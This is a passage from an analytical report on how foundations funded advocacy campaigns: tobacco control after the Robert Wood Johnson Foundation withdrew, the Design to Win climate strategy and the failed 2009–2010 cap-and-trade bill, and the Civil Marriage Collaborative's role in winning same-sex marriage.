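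His report was a rough draft, and he hadn't yet obtained Chaloupka's full evaluation. The main criticism still holds, because a correlation across states doesn't show how even one tax rise passed. The lobbying rules may partly explain why such an account is missing, since a foundation that can't pay for lobbying has little reason to publish the details of who lobbied whom.

Other factors were also reducing smoking. Cigarette consumption per head halved between 1960 and 2000, a decline that began decades before the foundation became involved. The 2011 assessment credits the foundation and its partners with reversing a stall in the early 1990s, but Chaloupka and colleagues attribute the stall to price cuts. In April 1993 Philip Morris cut the price of Marlboro by about 25 per cent, other companies followed, and consumption stopped falling. It fell sharply again when prices rose in the late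 1990s, partly because of taxes and partly because companies passed on the cost of settling lawsuits. The 1998 settlement also created the American Legacy Foundation, which ran anti-smoking advertisements and had a budget more than ten times the Campaign's.

The evaluation of ASSIST, which compared its 17 states with the rest of the country, is the nearest thing to a controlled test of state coalitions. Adult smoking fell slightly further in the ASSIST states, but the difference of 0.63 per cent only just reached statistical significance, and cigarette consumption per person did not differ significantly. The National Cancer Institute, which ran ASSIST, called this a rigorous demonstration that the programme worked. The comparison states had coalitions too, since most of the first 19 SmokeLess States grants had gone to states without ASSIST money. The test therefore probably understates the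 effect of having a coalition rather than none.

Sparks thinks it reasonable to assume that legislators would not have acted unless organised citizens demanded it. This assumption is more convincing for smoking bans than for taxes, which states also raise when short of money. The coalitions probably led some laws to pass earlier, but the evidence doesn't show how many or how much earlier.

### After the money

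In 2003 a new president, Risa Lavizzo-Mourey, decided to wind down the tobacco programmes and concentrate on childhood obesity. Soskis reports that the grassroots coalitions tended to fade once their grants ended. In 2011, however, Frisbee and Studlar described a network of American tobacco coalitions that still drew on public and private money, though researchers had paid little attention to how it was organised.

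The smoke-free laws lasted, and more followed. According to Chaloupka and colleagues, the number of states with major smoke-free laws, counting Washington, D.C., rose from 12 in 2004 to 32 in 2008, so most of these laws came after SmokeLess States had closed. Ten years of organising may have had a delayed effect, or the health charities and groups such as Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights may have been able to manage without the programme. Both could be true, since many of the coalitions had been based in those charities, which kept their own donors when the foundation left.

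Tax rises are less durable, because inflation erodes a tax set in cents per pack unless legislators raise it again. Smoking rates stopped falling between 2004 and 2009, and rose in 2008 and 2009. Cigarette prices held steady for much of the decade, so the foundation's departure may not explain this on its own.

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids survived the loss of its main funder. Its executive director, William Corr, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2005 that the campaign had never had a very active fund-raising department because it had the foundation's money. The foundation's final $14 million gave it three years to build one, and the cancer and heart charities were also contributing. The campaign later advised on the 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco. Its *Broken Promises to Our Children* reports that in the 2026 fiscal year states are putting just 3.4 per cent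 of their $21.7 billion in tobacco revenue into preventing smoking and helping people quit.

Government support has proved no more permanent than the foundation's. On 1 April 2025 the federal government dismissed nearly all the staff of the office that helped state tobacco programmes, according to the American Lung Association's *Key Findings*.

The foundation made its main attempt to broaden the movement as it was leaving tobacco control. From June 2004 to December 2010, its Tobacco Policy Change programme supported organisations in 33 states that worked with low-income people, communities of colour, tribal nations and gay, bisexual and transgender people. The foundation explains that tobacco policies had been slow to reach these groups, who suffer more from smoking-related disease. The programme cost $12 million, roughly an eighth as much as SmokeLess States. Its evaluators credited 21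 grantees with achieving comprehensive smoke-free rules and nine with contributing to tax rises, but again gave little detail on how they did it. Grantees had to choose from policies that research already supported, so they joined a campaign whose main goals others had set.

In 2013 the foundation returned with an $8 million grant to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2013) for a three-year push on taxes, smoke-free laws and help with quitting. The cancer and heart charities put in $1 million each, and this time the foundation matched their money.

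A later ten-year strategy gave more attention to groups rooted in the communities that tobacco harms most. CCHE's *RWJF catalyzes progress toward a more equitable commercial tobacco control movement* (2025), an assessment of the strategy's first half, found that these groups had become more visible in the national movement and had made larger organisations more aware of their concerns. It also found that people in these communities often had more pressing worries than tobacco. Small and grassroots groups still had less access to funding than others and less say in how the movement spent it.

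## Design to Win and the campaign for a carbon cap, 2007 to 2010

In 2006 several of America's largest climate funders hired a consulting firm, California Environmental Associates, to work out where charitable money would prevent the most greenhouse gas emissions. The firm's report, *Design to Win* (2007), guided much of climate philanthropy for the next few years. One of its main goals was a legal cap on carbon emissions, which the funders' grantees tried and failed to get through Congress in 2009 and 2010.

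### How the plan worked

Six foundations sponsored the report: Hewlett, Packard, Doris Duke, Joyce, Oak and the Energy Foundation, which other foundations had set up in 1991 to make energy grants on their behalf. The consultants combined published studies with advice from more than 150 experts. They calculated that keeping warming below 2 degrees Celsius would require cutting 2030 emissions by 30 billion tonnes, about half of what the world was forecast to emit that year if nothing changed. Existing technology could deliver about 25 billion tonnes of the cut at less than $100 a tonne. The consultants couldn't say where the other five billion would come from.

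The consultants used three filters to narrow the list of what foundations could work on. The most important was lock-in. A coal plant runs for more than 50 years, and China was building the equivalent of two a week, so stopping new plants was more urgent than cleaning up old ones. For the same reason, codes for new buildings took priority over repairs to existing ones.

The consultants also filtered measures by cost, using charts called cost curves that rank them by the price of each tonne of emissions avoided. Some measures, such as better insulation, save more than they cost but still don't happen, often because the landlord would pay for the work and the tenant would get the lower bill. Foundations could campaign for rules that removed such obstacles. They could leave many medium-priced improvements alone, because a price on carbon would make these worth doing. Among the expensive measures,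 they could push for policies to lower the cost of capturing carbon dioxide from power stations and burying it.

The remaining filter was geography. Nearly half of the possible cuts were in the United States, the European Union, China and India, so the plan concentrated on those four, plus the tropical forests of the Amazon, the Congo and Indonesia. What was left would cut yearly emissions by about 11 gigatonnes:

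| Area | Cut in 2030 (gigatonnes) | Philanthropic money needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2.9 | $75–100 million |
| Buildings | 2.3 | $120–140 million |
| Forests | 2.0 | $10–20 million |
| Industry | 1.8 | $130–150 million |
| Transport | 1.6 | $100–130 million |
| Carbon policy | not estimated | $90–120 million |
| Total | about 11 | $525–660 million |

Foundations were then spending about $210 million a year on climate change, and the report asked for roughly $600 million more.

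The budget in Design to Win had no line for organising voters. The report advised funders to educate voters, the media and legislators, and to build broad coalitions for energy reform, but it gave these tasks only a few lines in about 50 pages. Some of the money for carbon policy could have paid for organisers, though the report doesn't suggest it. Design to Win assumed that a carbon price was coming in America and Europe anyway, and that only "when" and "how" were undecided. On that assumption, it made sense to spend much more on designing a good law than on winning the vote.

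The plan's way of measuring success also gave little weight to politics. A closing table lists the tonnes of carbon dioxide that past grants had avoided per dollar: 507 for efficiency agreements with China's thousand largest industrial firms, but only 17 for fighting American coal plants. These figures relied on information from the Energy Foundation, one of the sponsors, and are less reliable than they appear, since the return on Chinese car standards is 314 tonnes per dollar on one page and 97 on another. The table also could not include a church or union branch that might sway a senator, because its influence could not be measured in tonnes.

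### ClimateWorks and the grants

In 2008 three foundations created ClimateWorks to carry out the plan. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*, Hewlett committed $500 million, the largest grant in its history, and contributions from Packard and McKnight brought the total above $1.1 billion. Hal Harvey, who had founded the Energy Foundation and then worked on Hewlett's environment grants, became chief executive. Inside Philanthropy's *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020) reports that ClimateWorks paid the consulting firm McKinsey nearly $45 million, mostly to develop its strategy. The strategy, which became known as the "Sudoku", divided the world into a grid of six regions and five economic sectors and estimated the emissions that could be saved in each square.

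The best record of where the money went is *Climate Shift*, by the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet (2011), which examwines nine foundations that had sponsored the plan or aligned themselves with it. Nisbet and four graduate students searched the databases, annual reports and tax returns available in January 2011 for grants with a substantial focus on climate, energy, greenhouse gases or carbon. He listed payments to ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation separately, presumably to avoid counting the same dollar twice.

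Nisbet counted 1,246 grants from 2008 to 2010, worth about $368 million, in the original version of his report, which Pielke (2011) quotes. An update that summer lists 1,248 grants and the same total. The true amount was probably higher, because only four of the nine foundations had published their 2010 grants. When Nisbet estimated the missing grants from earlier years' giving, the total rose to more than $560 million.

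Nisbet then sorted the grants by purpose, often putting one grant under several headings. Just under $40 million went to work whose aims included a national emissions cap, which is less than ClimateWorks paid McKinsey. Another $69 million supported unspecified climate policy, and some of this must have helped the cap too. Grants that mentioned public education or mobilisation totalled $33 million, though the short descriptions don't show how much went to organising and how much to publicity. Grants with an explicit focus on justice or equity totalled $450,000.

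Twenty-five organisations received just under half of the money. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank with Harvey on its board, received the most, $34.7 million.

Foundation grants made up only about 15 per cent of most big environmental groups' revenue, by Nisbet's estimate, so it would be wrong to conclude that the foundations directed them. A single donor, the billionaire Julian Robertson, gave the Environmental Defense Fund more than $40 million for climate work between 2005 and 2009. That group had championed emissions trading since the acid rain law of 1990, so the funders may have been following their grantees on this point.

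### The bill

Under cap-and-trade, the government limits total emissions and issues permits that add up to the limit. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply sells its spare permits to one that can't. Supporters hoped that a market-based design would attract businesses and Republicans. The Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and a few other groups had already joined General Electric, Duke Energy and some two dozen other companies in the U.S. Climate Action Partnership. The partnership offered an advantage to charities with a ceiling on their own lobbying, because the companies could lobby as much as they liked.

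The campaign also sought public support. Clean Energy Works, a coalition that included 50 religious, labour, national security and minority rights groups, employed more than 200 field organisers. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had announced plans to spend $100 million a year on persuading the public. In 2009 it spent $34 million on advertising and signed up 2.5 million supporters, a quarter of its target. The $100 million announcement mostly helped opponents of the cap, because a coal industry group used it to raise more money from its members.

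The House passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. In the Senate, supporters needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority blocks a bill by refusing to end debate. Their position worsened over the next year. In December a United Nations summit in Copenhagen ended without a binding agreement. Democrats lost their sixtieth seat in January 2010, and BP and ConocoPhillips left the Partnership in February. Activists from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against big government, pressed senators from swing states to withdraw their support. John Kerry and Joe Lieberman published a Senate version in May, but Democratic leaders gave up on it in July without a vote.

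### Why it failed

The Rockefeller Family Fund commissioned two post-mortems, one of them from the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol. In *Naming the Problem*, Skocpol (2013) compared the climate campaign with the one for health reform, which succeeded in the same Congress. Both campaigns offered industry a market-based bargain, but the health reformers also had Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups that pushed from the left. The climate groups put their effort into negotiating with companies and politicians. In *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, Nisbet (2018) sums up Skocpol's argument and similar ones by saying that the climate groups treated the public as "a kind of background chorus". When the Tea Party turned up in senators' home states, climate reformers had no comparable network of local supporters to answer it.

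The comparison is a good one because the two bills faced the same recession, president and Senate rules, but it has limits. Health reform offered voters something they could use themselves, and all 60 senators in the Democratic caucus voted for it in December 2009. Democrats from coal states had local reasons to fear a carbon price, and organisers could not easily have removed them. The climate campaign also had organisers, though Skocpol's defenders could fairly reply that 200 people who arrive to pass one bill are no substitute for local groups that have been meeting for years.

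Critics had made similar complaints long before the bill. In the early 2000s, they accused the Energy Foundation of sidelining activists and consumer groups and of warning grantees who questioned its goals that they might lose their funding. In 2007, however, the researchers Delfin and Tang found that grants from the Energy Foundation, Hewlett, Packard and others supported local activists as well as centrist national groups.

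Nisbet thinks the plan defined the problem too narrowly, treating climate change as a kind of pollution that a carbon price and existing technology could fix. The funders therefore gave little to government-backed innovation, adaptation, public health or jobs, and too much to a handful of groups. Several analysts whose work he reviews add that the funders missed a chance to compromise by neglecting nuclear power and carbon capture, which many conservatives liked.

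This criticism applies more to the grants than to the plan. *Design to Win* made carbon capture a priority and recommended spending $30 million to $40 million a year on it, but Nisbet found only $2.5 million in such grants over three years. His funder also had a stake in the argument. The Nathan Cummings Foundation paid for the 2011 study and, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?*, gave millions to the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that promotes nuclear power. These ties are relevant to his advice but give no reason to doubt his grant count.

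Defenders of the environmental groups blame conditions that no grant could have changed. Public concern about climate change peaked in 2006 and 2007, when unemployment was at its lowest for a decade, and fell as people lost their jobs. The filibuster allowed 41 senators to stop the bill. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* (2018) also points out that most climate policies impose costs now for benefits that come later and go largely to people in other countries.

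The defenders' best argument, made in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, is that business no longer had the most influence over Republicans, having lost it to a network of ideological billionaires and the think tanks, media outlets and campaign groups they funded. If so, a deal with General Electric could not deliver Republican votes, and perhaps nothing could. Skocpol agrees with much of this diagnosis but disagrees about what to do. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) reproduces data from her showing that Republican and Democratic voters had moved apart on environmental spending much less than their legislators had. That leaves some room for her remedy of organising those voters.

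### Did the opponents outspend them?

Bill McKibben, a founder of the campaign group 350.org, blamed the defeat on money from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the oil billionaires Charles and David Koch. Nisbet disagreed, estimating that in 2009 national environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy, compared with $259 million for conservative groups and trade associations. The press release *In cap and trade fight, environmentalists had spending edge over opponents* (2011) suggested that the campaign for the bill may have been the best financed political cause in history. Pielke, a policy scholar who had reviewed the study, described the contest as a fight between two Goliaths.

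The totals depend on some rough guesses because few groups report what they spend on climate. Nisbet assumed, for example, that climate took up 80 per cent of the Sierra Club's policy spending and half of the National Wildlife Federation's spending on education and advocacy. The environmental groups were also more restricted in their lobbying, since only 19 per cent of their spending came from affiliates that could lobby without limit, compared with about two thirds of their opponents' spending.

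The lobbying totals for the bill's supporters ($229 million) and opponents ($272 million) are close, but they cover every issue that each organisation lobbied on. Environmental groups account for only $12.8 million of the supporters' total. Most of the rest is corporate lobbying, including all of General Electric's lobbying that year. More than half of the opponents' total comes from the Chamber of Commerce, which was also fighting health reform. The main opponents spent $167 million on advertising and the main environmental groups spent $48 million, though much of the Chamber's share concerned other issues.

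Nisbet states most of these cautions himself, and some evidence favours him. In the two years before the House vote, interest groups that backed the bill gave House members nearly nine times as much as groups that opposed it. His figures contradict some environmentalists' claims that they were poor, but don't show that environmentalists had more of the kind of money that influences Senate votes than their opponents did.

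### What would settle the argument

The recession can't be the whole explanation. The Senate had already voted down a climate bill in 2003. In November 2010, with unemployment above 12 per cent, Californians voted 61 to 39 against Proposition 23, which would have suspended their state's climate law. Campaigners recruited 3,200 volunteers, and some analysts credit the win to groups in minority communities. But the campaign also raised $25 million, more than twice as much as the oil companies and their allies. Both Skocpol's supporters and people who think money decides these fights can therefore cite California as evidence.

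The most useful evidence on the Senate would be the private vote counts that party leaders kept in 2009 and 2010. If the bill ever had 51 firm supporters but not 60, the filibuster blocked it. If it never reached 51, the defenders need a different explanation. A researcher could test Skocpol's account by comparing wavering senators from states with similar unemployment and dependence on coal, to see whether those with active local climate groups held out longer. Nisbet's account would need proof that some Republican senators would have accepted a bill built around nuclear power and research, which records of negotiations with their offices might provide.

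### How climate funders changed

ClimateWorks did not last long in its original form. Gayle Peterson, who wrote a case study of its early years for Hewlett and Packard, told Inside Philanthropy that it was "a billion-dollar bet that went bust". She found that it lacked a clear structure, failed to attract other funders and took feedback poorly. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that an independent assessment, apparently Peterson's case study, became public only when WikiLeaks obtained the emails of John Podesta, a board member.

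Charlotte Pera took over as chief executive in 2012 and gave ClimateWorks a more modest role. It brought funders together, kept a database of who was paying for what, and filled gaps, especially in work across national borders. By 2020 only 12 per cent of its funding supported work in the United States.

Many funders also accepted some of the criticism. Justin Guay of the Packard Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that climate funders had been too technocratic, too top-down and "politically naïve". Packard helped start a foundation that supports Native-led groups in the Southwest. Inside Philanthropy's *With Federal Climate Action Back on the Table, How Will Funders Respond?* (2020) found that the main backers of cap-and-trade had put more money into grassroots work since 2009.

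The foundations' grants changed less than their language did. Nisbet counted 2,502 American climate and energy grants from 19 foundations between 2011 and 2015, worth $556.7 million. The funders had almost stopped paying for campaigns for a carbon price, which received less than $1 million. Work on fairness for poor and minority communities received $16.2 million, about 3 per cent of the total, up from $450,000 in his earlier count. The addition of new foundations to the sample doesn't fully explain the increase, because Kresge, which was in both counts, gave $9 million of the $16.2 million.

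Another $23.3 million went to mobilising the public on climate change. Most of it went to large national organisations, including $10 million for the Nature Conservancy and $8 million for a joint project of the big environmental groups. Nisbet writes that 20 organisations received more than half of all the money, although his figures work out at 41 per cent.

Funders who wanted to build a movement disagreed about who should be in it. Tom Steyer, a billionaire investor, wanted a progressive coalition that could beat Republicans in elections. Jonathan Pershing, who ran Hewlett's environmental grants, wanted to work with the centre and the right as well. Some foundations paid activists to fight pipelines and fracking, while others paid think tanks to win over conservatives who were annoyed by those campaigns.

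ClimateWorks estimated that foundations gave $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion to climate work in 2019, about eight times as much as in 2008. In 2018, 29 foundations pledged $4 billion over five years, according to *Climate Philanthropy and the Four Billion (Dollars, That Is)* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Kavate and Harris (2021), in *Climate Change and Clean Energy Philanthropy*, found that ten foundations still supplied half of recent American funding.

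Congress finally passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. It offered tax credits for wind, solar and nuclear power, carbon capture and electric cars, but had no cap or general carbon price. Democrats used a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster, and every Republican voted against the law. This supports the defenders' point about Senate rules and counts against the hope that a wider choice of technologies would bring in Republican votes.

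The budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025, which left the tax on foundations unchanged, ended the credits for wind, solar and electric cars early. It kept most of the support for nuclear power and carbon capture, so the technologies that climate funders had neglected were the safest from repeal. In September the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that lasting climate policy would need a new political coalition built around Americans' worries about affordability and health.

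## The funders' collaborative behind the campaign for same-sex marriage

When Senate leaders gave up on the carbon cap in July 2010, same-sex couples could marry in five states and Washington, D.C. Five years later the Supreme Court extended that right to the whole country. Many of the foundations that paid for the campaign had coordinated their grants since 2004 through a pooled fund, the Civil Marriage Collaborative. Like the climate funders, they had a written plan with numbers in it, but advocates wrote this one.

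### How foundations came to fund marriage

In 1990 three couples who wanted to marry in Hawaii asked the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Lambda Legal, a gay rights law group, to take their case, and both refused. A local lawyer took it at half his usual rate, with small donors covering the cost, and in 1993 the state's supreme court ruled in the couples' favour. Soskis (2018), in *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality*, stresses that the major funders had no part in the case. In the quick backlash that followed, Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act in 1996, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, and by 2000 thirty states had passed laws against recognising them.

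Evan Wolfson, a Lambda lawyer who had wanted to take the Hawaii case, thought the movement needed an organisation devoted only to marriage. The Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund, a family foundation in San Francisco, offered him $10 million over four or five years if he could match it with money from other funders. He couldn't, so in 2001 the fund gave $2.5 million instead. That was the largest foundation award the gay rights movement had received, according to Freedom to Marry, the organisation it paid for. Freedom to Marry became independent in 2003 and operated on less than $1.5 million a year until 2009.

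The collaborative began in March 2004, after Massachusetts's highest court ruled for same-sex marriage but before the first weddings. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Civil Marriage Collaborative* (2018) counts 11 funders at the start. Soskis lists Haas, Ford, Open Society, Atlantic Philanthropies, the Bohnett Foundation and the Gill Foundation, set up by the Colorado software entrepreneur Tim Gill. The Proteus Fund, a charity that manages pooled funds, held the money. Members used the pool to back groups in states they thought promising, and applied what they learned to their own, much larger grants. In its first year the collaborative made 19 grants worth $935,000 in ten states.

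Proteus Fund's *History & Impact* lists 195 grants, 57 grantees and $153 million "in aligned funds" for the collaborative. Members gave most of that money directly rather than through the collaborative's pool, which was far smaller. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors puts the pool at just over $20 million, and Candid's *Funding the Marriage Equality Movement* puts it at roughly $2 million a year, which comes to about the same over 11 years. The average grant from the pool was only about $100,000. Wolfson has estimated that private donors gave the whole movement $120 million, which is less than the members' total alone, so the two figures must define marriage work differently.

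### The 2005 plan

In November 2004 voters in 11 states passed bans on same-sex marriage, with average support of 70 per cent, and some of the large gay rights groups considered retreating. In February 2005 the funders met their main grantees at the Gill Foundation's offices in Denver. By one account, a Gill staff member, Rodger McFarlane, shut the doors and said nobody would leave without a plan. Accounts differ on whether funders or activists pushed harder for a common strategy.

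In May ten organisations sent representatives to a two-day meeting in Jersey City, at the Gill Foundation's expense. The result, written mainly by Matt Coles of the ACLU, was *Winning Marriage* (Adams, Bonauto, Broaddus and colleagues, 2005). It set an intermediate goal for the next 15 to 20 years, known as 10/10/10/20, and sorted the states by what each could conceivably achieve in that time:

| Goal | Example states |
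|---|---|
| Marriage | California, Connecticut, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island, Vermont, Washington |
| Civil unions, with nearly all the state-law rights of marriage | Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Iowa, Maine, Minnesota, New Hampshire, New Mexico, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin |
| Limited partnership rights or anti-discrimination laws | Alaska, Arizona, Colorado, D.C., Florida, Michigan, Montana, Nebraska, Ohio, Utah |
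| Friendlier attitudes and local laws | About 20 others, mostly in the South and the Plains |

The group called the lists illustrations, and they look hasty, because Florida and Nebraska are in two columns of the original and Nevada is in none. The sorting was still good, since all 12 states that had legalised same-sex marriage by May 2013 came from the first two rows, seven from the first and five from the second.

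The first stage was to keep same-sex marriage legal in Massachusetts, win it in two or three more states within five years and defeat an expected ban in California. Advocates would choose states where opponents could not easily overturn a win by amending the state constitution. Elsewhere they would try to change public attitudes and secure lesser protections. In the second stage they would move into moderate states, using civil unions as a step towards marriage and asking voters to repeal some of the bans.

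They would only then ask Congress or the Supreme Court to deal with the remaining states. The group argued that both had usually been more willing to bring a few hold-outs into line than to set a new national norm. An early Supreme Court victory could also backfire by sending a constitutional amendment against same-sex marriage to the states, and fighting it would take five to seven years.

*The 2005 Decision To Go Forward With The Fight For Marriage Equality* (BuzzFeed News, 2015) published the paper and compared its plan with what happened. The movement beat its early target, adding four states and Washington, D.C., by the start of 2010. But it lost California in 2008, and by May 2012 thirty states had constitutional bans. The working group had expected to repeal many of those bans at the ballot before going to the federal government, but voters had repealed none of them by the time the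 Supreme Court heard the final case.

### Who did what

Legal groups such as Lambda, the ACLU and Gay & Lesbian Advocates & Defenders (GLAD) chose and argued many of the court cases. State coalitions recruited volunteers and lobbied their legislators. Freedom to Marry supplied research, advice and money. About a fifth of the funds it raised were for political work. The collaborative could fund only charitable work, chiefly public education. When a vote approached, its grantees wound down their work and campaign groups with 501(c)(4) money took over.

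*Winning Marriage* had also called for the means to help friendly politicians and hurt hostile ones, which no foundation could pay for. Gill pursued this work through the Gill Action Fund, a 501(c)(4). In 2006 it targeted 70 candidates, 50 of whom lost, though Democrats did well generally that year.

The campaign in New York combined foundation grants with political donations. Gill spent $1 million in 2008 to help Democrats win the state senate, but in 2009 the new senate rejected a marriage bill, with several Democrats voting no. Gill then backed a campaign that unseated three senators who had opposed the bill. The collaborative gave nearly $1.3 million to the foundation of the state's main gay rights group, the Empire State Pride Agenda. Freedom to Marry persuaded quarrelling organisations to sign an agreement to work under one new body. Paul Singer, a Republican hedge fund manager with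 a gay son, brought in other Wall Street donors, and Governor Andrew Cuomo made a marriage bill a priority. It passed in June 2011, doubling the share of Americans living in states with same-sex marriage.

This is some of the better evidence that the funders made a difference, because the same legislature had rejected same-sex marriage 18 months earlier. The governor also played a part in the outcome.

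### Proposition 8 and the message research

California's supreme court legalised same-sex marriage in May 2008. In November voters reversed the decision by passing Proposition 8 with 52 per cent of the vote, although its opponents had outraised its supporters by $44 million to $39 million. In *Our Impact*, the centrist think tank Third Way counted 30 losses and no wins for the movement at the ballot box. In 2009 voters in Maine repealed a same-sex marriage law that their legislature had just passed.

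After these defeats, the collaborative halved the number of states it funded. To get money, a state group now had to submit a detailed plan for public education and polling that showed it had a realistic chance of winning. Freedom to Marry grew from five staff to forty, and its income rose from $2.5 million in 2010 to $12.2 million in 2014.

The funders also paid for research into why they kept losing. A 2005 study for the Gill Foundation had found that 57 per cent of respondents thought gay Americans did not share their basic values. From 2006, members of the collaborative financed long interviews, focus groups and test advertisements in California. One advertisement, designed to create empathy with gay couples, ran for a week in one county but not in a control county. Support rose 11 points in the test county and stayed flat in the control. The test county was later the only one in Southern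 California to reject Proposition 8, but its voters may have been more supportive to begin with.

In 2010 Thalia Zepatos of Freedom to Marry and the pollster Lisa Grove reviewed more than 85 data sets from earlier state campaigns, and several organisations began sharing their research privately. *Why Marriage Matters* (Erickson 2011) summarises the main findings. In Oregon, pollsters asked why "couples like you" marry, and 72 per cent said it was to acknowledge their love and commitment publicly. When asked why gay couples might want to marry, 42 per cent cited rights and benefits such as tax advantages, and 22 per cent didn't know.

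Campaigners had encouraged this misunderstanding by talking about the 1,138 federal rights that come with marriage, and undecided voters reasonably concluded that civil unions would be enough. In a national poll, only 9 per cent of the undecided middle chose "a basic human right" as the best reason to let gay couples marry. The new advertisements talked about commitment and family, and often featured parents or grandparents explaining how they had changed their minds. Freedom to Marry launched a $10 million campaign with this message in early 2011.

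The research shows what voters thought much more clearly than what would change their votes. In Third Way's *Talking to the Middle*, most people who believed gay couples married for love were comfortable with same-sex marriage, and most who believed they married for benefits were not. In Maine, people who had talked about marriage with a gay person had voted 63 to 37 to keep the marriage law. But people who already approve of same-sex marriage are presumably more likely to have that conversation and to think well of gay couples' motives for marrying.

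### The 2012 votes

In November 2012 voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington approved same-sex marriage, and voters in Minnesota rejected a constitutional ban. Both the campaign's message and its funding had changed since California's vote on Proposition 8, though advocates of the new message usually treat the four wins as proof that it worked. The two sides had raised similar sums over Proposition 8, but in 2012 supporters of same-sex marriage raised nearly $42 million across the four states and their opponents about $11 million. Much of the supporters' money came early enough to buy cheaper television time. The Advocate (2012) reported that advertising prices in the Seattle market had doubled in recent months.

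Political Research Associates (2013), a group that studies the American right, argued that the opponents had changed too, moving away from messages that had won them earlier votes. President Obama had also endorsed same-sex marriage in May 2012, and polls afterward showed support among Black voters rising by as much as ten points.

Maryland does not fit the funders' account well. Freedom to Marry judged that the state did not meet its benchmarks and gave the campaign there advice but no money or staff. The campaign still won, with money from another national gay rights group, the Human Rights Campaign, and heavy support from Governor Martin O'Malley, whose own pollsters refined the messages.

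The collaborative commissioned an evaluation of the four campaigns, which Soskis discusses in detail. The best evidence came from Maine, where the collaborative spent $1.6 million, nearly half of it on work in 2010 and early 2011. No ballot campaign was running then, so the evaluators could look at the effect of public education by itself. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 47 per cent in November 2009 to 53 per cent in June 2011 and stayed there until the vote. But the evaluation had no comparison state, and support was also rising nationally. A national poll had found a majority in favour by August 2010, before the new messages were in wide use.

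In Washington, the evaluators credited a media campaign costing just under $1.5 million with adding one to three points to support. Even if all three points came from opponents, the campaign would have shifted the margin by six points, less than the margin of more than seven by which the measure passed.

### Did the funders cause the win?

Soskis thinks the campaign would probably not have succeeded so quickly without philanthropic money. He is less sure how much credit any particular grant deserves, or whether same-sex marriage would eventually have come without such grants. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned his review, also pointed to the growing numbers of people who were openly gay and of people who knew someone who was.

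In the campaign's own polling, at least half of the shift came from people changing their minds, so younger voters replacing older ones can't explain all of it. But many of those people said they had changed because they got to know a gay person, and Gill calls coming out by far the most important of the other forces. Dearing and Flamang, consultants at Bridgespan, add the networks that activists had built during the AIDS epidemic and friendlier portrayals on television. Their account relies partly on interviews with Wolfson and a former co-chair of the collaborative, who had less reason than most to play down the organised campaign. Eskridge (2021), in *Marriage Equality's Lessons*, lists the group's intensity and dispersion first among his lessons. Gay people have relatives in every county and both parties, including in the families of some Republican billionaires.

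The funders' account is harder to reconcile with the court cases, because several of the decisive ones were brought contrary to their plan. In 2009 Chad Griffin, a political consultant, set up the American Foundation for Equal Rights to challenge Proposition 8 in federal court. Nine major gay rights groups publicly condemned federal lawsuits as premature, and Gill criticised the plan at one of his own donor events. Griffin raised the money largely in Hollywood. The funders were not united either, as the Bohnett Foundation, a member of the collaborative, eventually became a major backer. When Edith Windsor wanted to challenge the Defense of Marriage Act after receiving a large tax bill on her wife's estate, leading groups told her too that it was the wrong time. A private lawyer took her case for free, and the ACLU later joined.

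Both cases reached the Supreme Court in 2013. The justices dismissed the appeal over Proposition 8 on procedural grounds, which restored same-sex marriage in California, and struck down the federal ban on recognizing same-sex marriages by five votes to four. Lower courts then quickly overturned state bans, and by early 2015 same-sex couples could marry in 37 states. That June, the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, again by five to four. Private lawyers had started the *Obergefell* cases in three of the four states involved.

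The state-by-state work still mattered to the result. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote both majority opinions, pointed to the states that had already changed their laws and to the long public debate. He probably would not have done so in 2005, when there was only one such state. The most defensible claim for the funders is that they helped win New York and perhaps Maine, kept organisations going after defeats that might have ended the campaign, and so gave Kennedy a record to cite. The lawyers who ignored the funders' timetable brought the issue to him years earlier than the funders had planned.

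### What the campaign left out

Many gay activists had never wanted marriage to come first. Some saw it as a patriarchal institution to avoid, and others thought jobs and safety were more urgent. According to *Winning Marriage*, some of its own working group would have preferred another priority. They signed because they believed that courts and opponents had already made marriage the central issue. A researcher at the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, a watchdog for foundations, later complained that the movement's leaders had mostly been its least marginalised members, white and well-educated men who were not transgender. The campaign's most influential donors were also very rich.

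The funders replied that marriage would open the way to other rights. Wolfson argued that the subject of marriage would make Americans see gay people as couples and families, and that other protections would follow. The working group promised that the campaign would build an organisation useful for every other goal, and a separate group was about to start planning for anti-discrimination laws.

Most foundation money for gay and transgender causes went to work other than marriage. Between 1970 and 2010, foundations put 9.8 per cent of their grants for these causes into marriage and civil unions. From 2010 to 2015 the top 100 foundations gave these causes $784 million, while Freedom to Marry raised about $45 million between 2011 and 2015, some of it from individuals. These figures don't measure the attention that national leaders gave to marriage or the favours that state groups used up with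 legislators, both of which were probably scarcer than grants.

The prediction about other rights partly came true. After *Obergefell*, a woman could marry her girlfriend in any state, but in many states her employer could still fire her for it. The Supreme Court outlawed most such firings in 2020, when it ruled that the federal ban on sex discrimination at work covers gay and transgender employees. Congress has still not passed a general law protecting gay and transgender people from discrimination in housing, services and public places.

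### After the ruling

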